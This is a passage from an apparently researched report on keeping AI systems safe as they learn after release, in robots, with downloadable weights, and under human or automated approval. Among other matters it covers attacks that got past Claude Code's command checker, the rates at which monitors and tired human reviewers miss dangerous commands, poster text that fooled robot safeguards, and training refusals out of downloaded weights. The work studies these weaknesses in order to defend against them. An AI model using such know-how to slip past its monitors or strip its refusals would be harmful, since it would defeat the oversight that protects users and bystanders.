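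Here *P*(*y*) is the probability that the updated model gives answer *y*, *Q*(*y*) is the probability that the earlier model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Evaluators average the divergence over a mix of inputs.

What matters for safety is the change in the probability of a harmful answer. This can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

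TV(*P*, *Q*) ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the developer caps the KL divergence of each update at 0.000001, the inequality allows a shift of about 0.07 percentage points per update. These shifts can add up, so after 100 updates the bound on the failure rate has grown from 0.1 per cent to about 7 per cent. At Cursor's fastest pace of one update every five hours, 100 updates would take three weeks.

The developer can avoid this growth by applying the same cap to the divergence from the evaluated checkpoint instead of from the previous version. The total shift then never exceeds 0.07 points, and the failure rate stays below about 0.17 per cent no matter how many updates follow.

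The 7 per cent is a worst case. Pinsker's inequality is loose when failures are rare, and a sharper calculation that looks only at whether an answer is harmful gives about 1 per cent after 100 updates, still ten times the tested figure. The rate would reach that level only if every update pushed in the same direction, which could happen if satisfied users keep rewarding compliance, as with CodeBot.

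The stable bound leaves the system very little room to learn. At a total variation distance of 0.0007, the learning system differs from the tested one in effect on only about 7 answers in 10,000. Raising the divergence cap to 0.02 would allow more learning, but the failure rate could then rise by 10 percentage points. The cap also has to cover whole answers, because divergence accumulates over the word fragments in an answer. A cap of 0.000001 per fragment would allow the failure rate to shift by 2.2 points over an answer of 1,000 fragments.

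The bound, like the test result it starts from, does not cover a change in the inputs, such as security researchers replacing web designers among CodeBot's customers. It also does not protect against rare catastrophic failures. For example, one in ten million inputs might be a request that the tested model refused 999 times out of 1,000. The updated model could comply with it every time, and the average divergence would still be below 0.000001. A service with a million requests a day would receive this one about every ten days, but an attacker who knew about it could send it at will. The bound also gives every failure the same weight, whether it is a rude reply or a recipe for a biological weapon.

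If evaluators test every version afresh, they need not assume anything about drift. To be 95 per cent confident that all 100 versions have failure rates below 0.1 per cent, they would need to run about 7,600 tests on each version, or 760,000 in total, without a failure. They could run that many automated tests with short text prompts, but not tests that replay months of an agent's history.

Another approach is to limit the weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight such that every combination within the ranges meets a required standard on the original task. After any update, the software moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, even if an attacker chose the data. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to agents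 that learn by trial and error.

This is close to a strict guarantee, but so far only for small problems. The calculation becomes looser as networks get deeper and wider, until the early layers can hardly change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When they moved to a standard image network with 18 layers, they updated only the last layer after the first task. The guarantee also covers the original mix of inputs, and because they can check only a finite sample, they add a margin. With 3,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 2.2 percentage points.

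### Training methods that preserve refusals

Researchers have mostly tried to reduce the damage that further training does to a large language model's safety, rather than prove a limit on it. In their experiments, they train an open model on ordinary tasks and then count how often it answers harmful requests.

One approach, replay, mixes old lessons with the new ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found that a version called dark experience replay (DER) gave the best overall balance of safety and usefulness. It stores harmful prompts together with the numerical scores that the safe model gave to each possible next word fragment. During later training the model minimises

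error on the new task + λ × (squared departure from the stored scores)

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. For LLaMA2-7B learning school mathematics, 250 stored examples were enough to keep harmful answers at 0.5 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent after ordinary training. Its mathematics score was 22.0 per cent instead of 24.8.

Regularisation penalises changes to the model directly, without storing old examples. With elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered most for safety, LLaMA2-7B still answered 44.8 per cent of harmful requests. Penalising changes in the model's internal representations instead lowered this to 2.7 per cent. That method remained effective when a tenth of the new training data was harmful, but when a fifth was, the model answered 55.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 3.5 per cent under DER.

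A developer can also choose what the model learns from. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each training example would change the model's weights. The examples with the largest effect did the most damage to safety. Many of them required very short answers, whereas the model had learned to give longer ones. Bach and colleagues therefore trained only on the 20% of examples whose effect was closest to the median. They tested this on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension.

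Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, limit weights and activations together. A layer of a network multiplies its weights *W* by the activations *h* that reach it. Before the layer's final non-linear step, the change in its output is approximately

*W*₀Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*₀

where the subscript 0 marks the values in the safe model and Δ marks the change. Controlling only the weights leaves the first term free, and controlling only the activations leaves the second. Peng and colleagues restrict weight updates to directions that barely affect the layer's output on known harmful prompts. They also use a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into individual features, to find the features linked to refusal, and they penalise changes in those.

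| Method | Model and new training data | Harmful answers after ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (DER) | LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Replay (DER) | LLaMA2-7B, mathematics with 10% harmful data | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Sample selection | Qwen2.5-7B, four tasks in sequence | 36.7% | 10.2% |
| Sample selection | LLaMA-3.1-8B, four tasks in sequence | 44.2% | 18.3% |
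| Joint limits | Llama-3-8B, average of three tasks | 66.0% | 9.8% |
| Joint limits | Mistral-7B, average of three tasks | 64.5% | 24.2% |

The three teams used different sets of harmful requests, so the table can't be used to rank their methods. The improvements are large, but each method has a drawback or was tested only narrowly. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the DER model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary training. Alssum and colleagues tested only one round of new training. Over four rounds, sample selection left Qwen2.5's rate of harmful answers at about five times the original model's 2.1 per cent, and it needed 51 per cent more computation. The joint limits became less effective when Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate, with harmful answers rising from 35 to 68 per cent. All these models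 have 9 billion weights or fewer, and none went through hundreds of updates from live users.

Bach and colleagues also tried penalising KL divergence from the original model, the quantity in the drift calculation. This hardly helped, and Qwen2.5 still answered 33.5 per cent of harmful requests. The result is consistent with the bound, which assumes a hard cap on divergence. With a penalty, training can still produce large drift if the improvement on the new task outweighs the penalty.

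### Gates, rollback and parts that stay fixed

A gated update has to pass tests before it reaches users, as Cursor's updates do. Whether it passes can depend on what the tests measure and which version it is compared with. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examined this with two models that plan a car's path, updating each on seven groups of recorded driving scenes. In half of the 12 runs with a planner called PlanTF, the final version matched recorded human driving better than the version first in service. In simulation, where the planner's decisions affect what happens next, the final version scored lower than the first in all 12 runs.

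A standard measure of forgetting also did not detect the damage, because it compares the final model with the model just after it learned each group, and on average the loss had already occurred by then. *Thomson* (2026) likewise argues that evaluators of a continually trained model must establish what has changed since the starting checkpoint.

Averages can hide individual failures, so Li and colleagues counted the scenes that the original planner passed and the updated one failed. In one run, the planner PlanTF initially passed 32 of 56 scenes. After full retraining, it failed 19 of those and passed 4 new ones. With replay, it failed 9 and passed 5 new ones, and its score changed by −0.074 (95 per cent interval −0.182 to +0.036). Because that interval includes zero, the replay update would be released under a rule that blocks only proven harm, but not under one that requires proof of no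 harm. The second rule makes more sense for a safety property, although it will block many harmless updates unless the test set is large. Across all 24 main runs, no update measurably improved on the original planner in simulation.

Rollback means returning the system to an earlier saved version. It works well if the developer has kept that version, along with its memory, and knows when the trouble began. Gradual drift makes it hard to know when the trouble began, and going back far enough to be safe also discards everything useful the system has learned since. Rollback can't undo a payment the system has already sent, although fixed permissions might have blocked the payment.

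A developer could also keep one part of the system stable and let another adapt. Chan compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of beliefs, in which logic and basic values sit at the centre and rarely change, while beliefs at the edges are revised through experience. In practice, developers freeze the original weights and train small added modules. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Static Models* that using a separate module for each task can almost eliminate forgetting, though learning one task then helps less with the others. Developers can also easily undo an update by removing its module.

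A model's behaviour can still change when its original weights are frozen. Bach and colleagues trained only small modules added to Qwen2.5, and ordinary training still made the model far more likely to answer harmful requests. In one of the driving experiments, the other planner had a frozen core and a small trainable module, and its simulation score fell from 0.823 to 0.318. When the same groups of scenes came in reverse order, the score fell only to 0.776.

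A frozen copy is more useful as a fallback. The operator runs both models, compares their probabilities as each answer is generated, and switches to the frozen copy before the learning model diverges too far. For example, if no answer may become more than twice as likely as under the frozen copy, the chance of a harmful answer can at most double on any input, including rare inputs that an average would hide. But this limit also blocks correct new answers that the frozen copy would almost never have given, and producing such answers is often the point of learning.

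Finally, evaluators could check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal have survived an update. Bach and colleagues shift the weights in 100 random directions and measure how far they can move before safety fails. Earlier research had found that safety tends to collapse abruptly, so a model can pass every refusal test even when a small further change would make it unsafe. Comparing refusal-linked features before and after an update, as Peng and colleagues do during training, is a more direct check. It requires access to the model's internals and a good sparse autoencoder, and it might miss a failure if later layers stop responding to a feature that still looks intact. Training a model to preserve those features also makes them weaker evidence, so a developer who wants an independent check would have to leave some of them out of the training penalty.

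## Does safety learned in words carry over to physical actions?

Engineers now build many robot controllers by further training a language model on movements. In the experiments on continual learning, further training eroded refusals. Controllers built this way also do not produce the text in which a refusal would appear.

### How a language model comes to control a robot

A vision-language-action model has three parts, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers. The language backbone, an ordinary language model such as LLaMA, processes those numbers and the instruction. An action decoder then turns the result into commands for the robot's joints or hand. In one design, engineers divide each range of movement into small steps and give each step its own token, so the model produces a movement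 token by token, as it would a sentence. Other decoders output the command values directly, or start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth movement.

The backbone has already learned from text and images on the internet. Developers then train the model to imitate demonstrations, many of them by people operating a robot remotely. For each demonstration they minimise

−Σ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *l*)

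where *l* is the instruction, *o*₁…*o*ₜ is what the robot has observed up to time *t*, and *P* is the probability the model gives to *a*ₜ, the movement in the demonstration. The sum gets smaller as the model makes the demonstrated movements more likely. Nothing in it depends on whether anyone should have followed the instruction, and the demonstrations mostly show someone following it successfully.

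A language model can refuse by writing something else, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) can only output the next movement. It can refuse only through a movement, such as drawing back the arm, and ordinary demonstrations don't teach it to do this. In the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) counts the restriction to physical actions as an advantage because it minimises the usual risks of harmful text. The company advises developers to add a separate reasoning model to judge whether a task is safe.

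### Reaching the goal and still doing damage

A robot that hands a knife to a toddler slowly and without bumping into anything has moved safely but made an unsafe decision. Instruments can measure the safety of its motion, which concerns force, speed and collisions. The safety of its decision depends on whether it should take the action at all, given the object, the person nearby and the purpose. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, point out that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact.

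Even motion is less safe than the usual scores suggest, because robot benchmarks mostly check whether the object ended up in the right place. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked each run of existing simulated tasks against up to eight limits. These included a contact force of 200 newtons (about the weight of a 20-kilogram object), a 5-millimetre shift of an object unrelated to the task, and a 15-degree tilt of a carried object, unless the task required tilting it. Fifteen models completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, but each broke a limit in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In simulated kitchens, 38 to 56 per cent of successful runs broke a limit.

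Models that completed more tasks were not safer. Among five that Fan and colleagues tested on the same kitchen scenes, task completion ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits varied only from 48.9 to 52.0 per cent. A likely reason is that training rewards copying the movement or reaching the goal, regardless of how hard the arm pushes on the way. Some tasks may also be badly designed. In one, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a limit.

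*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added moving obstacles and simulated human hands, and counted a run as successful only if the robot broke no safety rule. The best of the eight VLAs tested, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 51 to 63 per cent of runs in the obstacle-avoidance tests. Many of the failures were harmless, with the robot hesitating until time ran out or picking up the wrong object.

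### The same movement in a safe and a hazardous scene

Decisions are harder to test, because a robot that fails at a hazardous task may just be clumsy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of scenes that call for the same movement in the same setting but differ in an object or a target. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stove in the other. A model that can do the first task has the skill for the second, so lack of skill does not explain whether it goes ahead.

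The collection has 51 hazardous tasks, covering food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and personal injury. For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues chose ten pairs and four models. They trained each model only on the safe tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each, and tested it early in training and again at the end. They recorded three stages:

- *Attempt*: the robot's hand comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object.
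- *Commit*: the hand or the object reaches a position from which the harm is about to follow, such as the space just above a bin into which the robot is to drop a wallet.
- *Success*: the robot completes the task, which in a hazardous scene means that the harm is done.

A stage counts only if the robot has been through the previous one. Averaged over the ten pairs, the results at the end of training were:

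| Model | Safe tasks completed | Hazards attempted | Hazards committed | Hazards completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 43% | 13% | 6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 70% | 44% | 22% |
| NORA | 28% | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| π0 | 36% | 80% | 61% | 33% |

The models that were better at safe tasks also completed more of the hazardous ones. Within each model, hazardous completions rose along with safe ones during training, although the training included no hazardous instructions. Completions alone are a poor measure of safety, as the commit column shows. π0 completed a third of the hazardous tasks but came close to causing harm almost twice as often, and then typically dropped or misplaced something.

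One task may be an exception. When the hazard was an egg in a microwave, π0 committed in 11 per cent of runs, compared with 35 per cent for the safe version, and the other three models also committed less often. This could reflect some caution, or eggs could just be hard to handle, and the measures can't distinguish the two.

Chen and colleagues then ran π0 on a real robot arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. They used a soft doll in place of a baby and disconnected the power strip. The arm completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the hazardous ones. When the task was to hand something to the doll, it completed 89 per cent of the safe trials and 82 per cent of the hazardous ones.

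They tried two remedies. The first was to train the model to refuse through movement. For every safe demonstration, they added a computer-generated one in which the robot receives a hazardous instruction, starts to move, and returns to its resting position before the commit stage. In simulation, π0's hazardous completions fell from 33 to 4 per cent and VLA-Adapter's from 22 to 1 per cent, with no loss on the safe tasks. On the real arm, π0's fell from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent.

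This is a large improvement, but the remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The models seem to have learned what hazardous scenes look like more than what makes them hazardous. The refusals also came from the same templates as the test scenes, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle kinds of hazard nobody thought to include.

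The second remedy left the VLA unchanged and added a separate model as a safety judge. Qwen3-VL-32B, which processes text and images, checked the instruction and a camera picture, and the software froze the arm if the model judged the task unsafe. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, because it classified throwing valuables away as safe. It also blocked a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

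The judge also depended heavily on words, detecting 92 per cent of hazards from the instruction alone but only 24 per cent from the picture alone. Chen and colleagues take its successes as a sign that vision-language models already contain a fair amount of knowledge about physical danger, and suspect that training on movements suppresses or bypasses it.

### When only the purpose changes

Karne and Balaji (2026) tested that suspicion more directly in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They kept the objects and the movement the same and changed only the reason given for the task. They paired each of five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, with harmful reasons that were implied, stated as fact or announced bluntly. They used harmless reasons of similar length as a control.

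π0.5 completed the task in 97.1 per cent of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4 to 96.6 per cent with a harmful one. With 175 runs at each level, a gap this small could easily be chance. The harmful purposes were not obscure, since human annotators recognised 82 per cent of those that the instruction only implied.

OpenVLA-OFT carried out none of the harmful requests, but this is not evidence of caution, because it failed all 560 runs in which the instruction included a reason, even a harmless one. It completed 19 of 20 runs when no reason was given. Its training had paired each task with a single fixed sentence, and it could not follow a longer one.

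Text guards flagged nearly all the instructions that stated the harm outright, but few of the others. A judge that can see the room may not do much better on those others, since it often can't tell from the kitchen why someone wants the stove turned on.

To find out whether the models still registered the harm internally, Karne and Balaji trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless instructions. They did this at three stages of each model's development: the original language model, the vision-language model made from it, and the finished VLA. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Before robot training, the scores were close to 1. Robot training lowered them by these amounts:

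| VLA | Harm implied | Harm stated as fact | Harm announced bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| π0.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The loss was greatest where the harm was only implied, and the text guards also did worst there. When used as an alarm, the probe on π0.5 flagged only 12 to 16 per cent of the harmful instructions.

A VLA with a lower score may still hold the information, either in a form that a linear probe can't read or in layers that Karne and Balaji did not search. A tally of the words in each instruction scored 0.97 or better, so the probes on the original models may partly have picked up vocabulary, but that can't explain the drop because every model received the same text. The study covers only one simulated kitchen, 51 reasons and two VLAs. Both VLAs had been fine-tuned on this benchmark, so the loss may come from that narrow training and not from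 robot training in general.

### Training that made robots safer

After robot training, developers can restore a model's refusals and also make its movements safer. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 runs by π0.5 and selected 607 pairs. Both runs in each pair started from the same position and reached the goal, but only one stayed within the safety limits. They then trained the model to prefer the safer run. On new starting positions, the share of runs within the limits rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three repetitions, while task completion fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. Language models receive the same kind of preference training, but here the preferences came from measured forces and tilts instead of a rater's opinion.

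SafeVLA, an earlier method that Fan and colleagues describe, trains a robot by trial and error in a purpose-built simulator. The robot earns reward for finishing tasks, and each safety violation adds to a separate penalty score. Training maximizes reward while keeping the average penalty score under a set limit. This makes violations rarer but does not rule them out in any particular run.

More safe examples may help a little. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, π0.5 collided in 10.0 per cent of the hardest hand-avoidance runs in LIBERO-Safety, down from 12.7 per cent. The difference is about four collisions in 150 runs, which could be luck. A conventional motion planner given the exact position of everything in the scene never collided.

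### Putting a language model back in charge

The largest gains have come from keeping a language model in the system to supervise the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google's robots do this. A reasoning model plans the task, talks to people and directs a VLA, which produces the movements. Because the reasoning model writes text, Google DeepMind could test it against its content policies for chat models, and the model did about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

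Google tests the physical judgment of such models with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, for which other models turned injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into written scenarios and videos. The newest, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 and contains prompts that disguise unsafe requests. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, which now supervises the robot, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for the previous supervisor. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8 and 73.5 per cent. By either account, failures fell by more than 95 per cent.

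The new system also checks the robot's reasoning while it moves. According to Infobae, this raised the robot's rate of safely completed tasks by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people.

Safety learned in words carries over to a robot when a model that works in words approves the robot's actions. But this protects only against hazards that the model notices, and models still miss many that nobody mentions. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested models on 1,092 single scenes and 540 longer sequences. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, made a fully correct safety decision in 56.1 per cent of the scenes and 61.5 per cent of the sequences. In LIBERO-Safety, a smaller model, RoboBrain2.0, refused 80 per cent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 per cent of those with a subtle trap.

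The supervisor can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Dry runs, logs and undo outside a computer

An AI agent that edits a database can practise on an exact copy. An edit that works there should work on the original, and if something still goes wrong, the operator can read the log and restore yesterday's version. Robot operators have only an approximate equivalent of each of these steps.

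A robot's dry run is a simulation, which has to approximate friction, worn parts and human behaviour. Fan and colleagues note that their physics software calculates contact once per time step, which smooths out short, hard impacts, so the forces it reports depend partly on the software. But the problem they found also appeared in a small trial on a physical arm, where 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

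By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 simulated runs without harm put the rate of harm in the simulator below about 0.1 per cent. If the simulator and reality disagree about the outcome in up to 2 per cent of runs, the real rate could still be as high as 2.1 per cent. Running more simulations lowers only the simulator's 0.1 per cent. To show that the disagreement is no more than 2 per cent, engineers would need about 150 matched runs on a real robot with no disagreements.

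A sandbox for a robot is a fenced room that protects people by keeping them out, but many of the dangers that matter involve people. Chen and colleagues were right to use a doll and a disconnected power strip, but their trials therefore show only how the arm responds to something that looks like a baby. A real baby moves and grabs, and the arm might respond to it differently.

A robot's log records what its sensors detected and how the model interpreted it. If the camera missed a spill, the spill probably won't be in the log either. The robot also makes its decisions using this imperfect sensor data. The company Robocurve found that robots exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27 per cent of its tests, and in 88 per cent when researchers blurred the camera images, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*.

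Undo is the hardest safeguard to replace when an AI acts physically. Resetting a simulation restores a broken glass, but *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, warns that such resets do not demonstrate physical recovery. Rolling back a model's weights does not clean up hot oil that a robot has spilled, and a falling pan cannot be paused while a person decides whether to approve the robot's next action.

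### One set of weights in many robots

A manufacturer will usually install the same weights in every robot of a given model, so the robots share their mistakes. Suppose 1,000 homes get a new type of stove, and any one controller has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling it. If the homes had 1,000 independently developed controllers, about ten robots would fail. If the robots all run the same weights, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none fail and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. (In practice, differences in lighting and layout would prevent some of these failures.) A thousand accidents may overwhelm a repair service that can handle ten a week.

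Shared weights also make a second robot less reliable as a backup. Two robots that each miss a hazard 1 per cent of the time will both miss it in about one case in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but may both miss it in one case in 100 if they run the same weights and see the same scene. An attack that fools one robot is also likely to fool the others. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags got past robots' language-based safeguards.

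The same uniformity makes repair simpler, since one corrected set of weights will fix every robot that receives it, but delivering the weights can be slow. Alt and colleagues expect that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would avoid the visits, but it creates security and privacy risks and lets a faulty update reach every robot at once. The manufacturer can limit that last risk by sending new weights to a few robots first, though a small trial is unlikely to include the rare situation in which the whole fleet would fail.

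## What is left when no person and no company server stands between the model and its effects?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and step in, and a person who approves each action can stop it before it happens. Designs that lose one of these safeguards often lose the other too. For example, a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second can't wait for a distant server or a person's answer. Someone who downloads a model can run it where its developer can't see it, and decides whether anyone checks what it does.

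### What a developer loses along with the server

Hosting lets a developer keep records, improve guards after release, close accounts and replace a bad version for everyone at once. Anthropic, for example, has improved a guard in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", a second model checks risky commands before they run. Apollo Research, a British safety company, looked for attacks that got past this check, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checking model more information about the code it was protecting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across Apollo's attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen.

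Much less of this is possible once a copy of the model has left the building:

| What the developer can do | Hosted model | Closed model on board a robot | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records of use | Yes | Only if the robot stores and sends them | No |
| Improve a guard after release | Yes | When the robot next receives an update | Only if the user installs it |
| Cut off a user | Yes | Can refuse further copies and updates | No |
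| Recall a bad version | Yes | Needs a connection or a visit | No, because copies remain |

Developers can still choose who receives an on-board model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), only a group of trusted testers can currently get that model. A model also keeps its trained refusals when it runs on-board, but anyone who has the weights can train them away. Users can add a text guard and keep logs locally, but those who intend harm have no reason to.

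### How far downloadable models trail

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each major model with downloadable weights, Raschka compared the date the weights came out with the date a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a fixed index. Most of the gaps were two to six months, according to HeadTopics' summary of the analysis, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and the closed model it matched was 93 days old.

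If these scores are a fair guide to dangerous abilities, a safeguard that exists only on a company's server gives a few months of protection before similar abilities are available without it.

The largest open models are hard to run, however. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article on a Mozilla report, says the earlier Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla's set-up for it uses at least 64 AI chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people therefore have to use the largest open models through a hosting company, which can keep logs and close accounts. But the host controls these safeguards, not the developer, and a customer who dislikes them can switch hosts.

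Robot models are much smaller. On 4 December the Spanish company Multiverse Computing published Ash, a compressed version of the robot model π0.5, for anyone to download. menow.fr's *Ash fait tourner une IA de robot sans cloud* reports that Ash has about 1.5 billion weights and runs on a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Shrinking a robot model enough to run without a server need not make it less capable. In a simulated test, the version of Ash for general arm tasks completed 41.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 30.6 per cent for the original model as Multiverse ran it.

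*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons to run the model on the robot: wireless connections are unreliable, some private camera images can't leave the building, and objects may move while the robot waits for a server's reply.

A robot can also combine on-board and hosted models. Le Fil Robotique's *Transfert VLA* (2026) describes a system in which a small on-board model does the work and a larger hosted model takes over when failure looks likely. In simulation, this raised the success rate by 11 to 22 percentage points over the small model alone. As a safeguard, however, it would have a large gap, because the server receives only the tasks that the small model is likely to fail and would never receive a hazardous task that the small model can do well.

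### Why nobody can approve a robot's movements one by one

Suppose a controller issues 50 commands a second. A person approving each one would have 20 milliseconds per command. If the robot's hand moves at one metre per second, it covers 2 centimetres in that time. If a person takes one second to react to a problem, the hand will travel a metre and the controller will issue 50 more commands before the person presses the stop button.

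Some current robots are faster still. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid in which one network sets joint targets 200 times a second and another turns them into motor commands 1,000 times a second. Others are slower. The robot in *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) gets new arm positions five times a second, while a separate program sends commands to its walking base 50 times a second.

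These rates slightly overstate the problem, because most VLAs produce a batch of movements at a time, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before calling the model again. The 18 models that Xu and colleagues measured produce between 5 and 50 actions per call. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 50 lasts two and a half seconds, which is long enough for a person to press a button.

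Approving each batch would slow the robot down considerably. *vla.cpp* (2026) gives a formula for a robot that stops to wait for each new batch:

actions per second = *S* / (*L* + *S*Δ*t*)

Here *S* is the number of actions in a batch, *L* is the wait for the next batch and Δ*t* is the time each action takes. An industrial arm in that study carried out batches of 25 actions, each taking 0.05 seconds. With the fastest software the wait was 0.11 seconds, which gives about 18 actions a second. Adding one second for a person's approval lowers this to about 11. The person would also have to judge 25 sets of joint positions in that second, and would get a new batch every 2.4 seconds.

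Longer batches would give the person more time, but Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that a robot reacts more slowly to changes around it when it carries out more actions between calls to the model. If it completes a batch lasting two and a half seconds, its hand could move two and a half metres based on an old image. The safeguard that protects people during that time has to be automatic and on the robot, such as a controller that limits force or stops the arm.

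### When there is time but too much to read

A coding agent can wait as long as necessary for approval. Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and by August 2026 the company reported 97 per cent.

Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To test whether people still read them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more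 requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. The robot arm that needed approval every 2.4 seconds would reach 50 requests in two minutes.

The automatic check in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. A tired human reviewer therefore adds very little as a second layer.

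These testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so the study probably overstates how careless people are with their own projects. It also comes from a company that wanted to change its product in this direction. But data from real use suggest that many customers had already given up on approving commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

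Auto mode replaces the person with a model for most decisions. Edits inside the project and commands that only read files go ahead without a check. For the rest, a checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the content of web pages and files, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. If nobody is there, it ends the run.

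The second pass trades some safety for fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced the rate of wrongly blocked actions from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but the share of dangerous actions it missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

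This substitute for human approval makes the safeguards depend on hosting again. The check runs on a Claude model, and a program on Anthropic's servers screens incoming text for planted instructions. Someone who runs a downloaded agent at home has neither unless they install their own versions.

### Interrupting, advising and approving in advance

A person can supervise an agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. This approach focuses Kai's attention on the actions that matter most, but it protects against a sudden mistake only if Kai is watching or the mistake can be undone.

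Driverless taxis show how little human attention each machine gets when one person covers many. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 working hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride on average.

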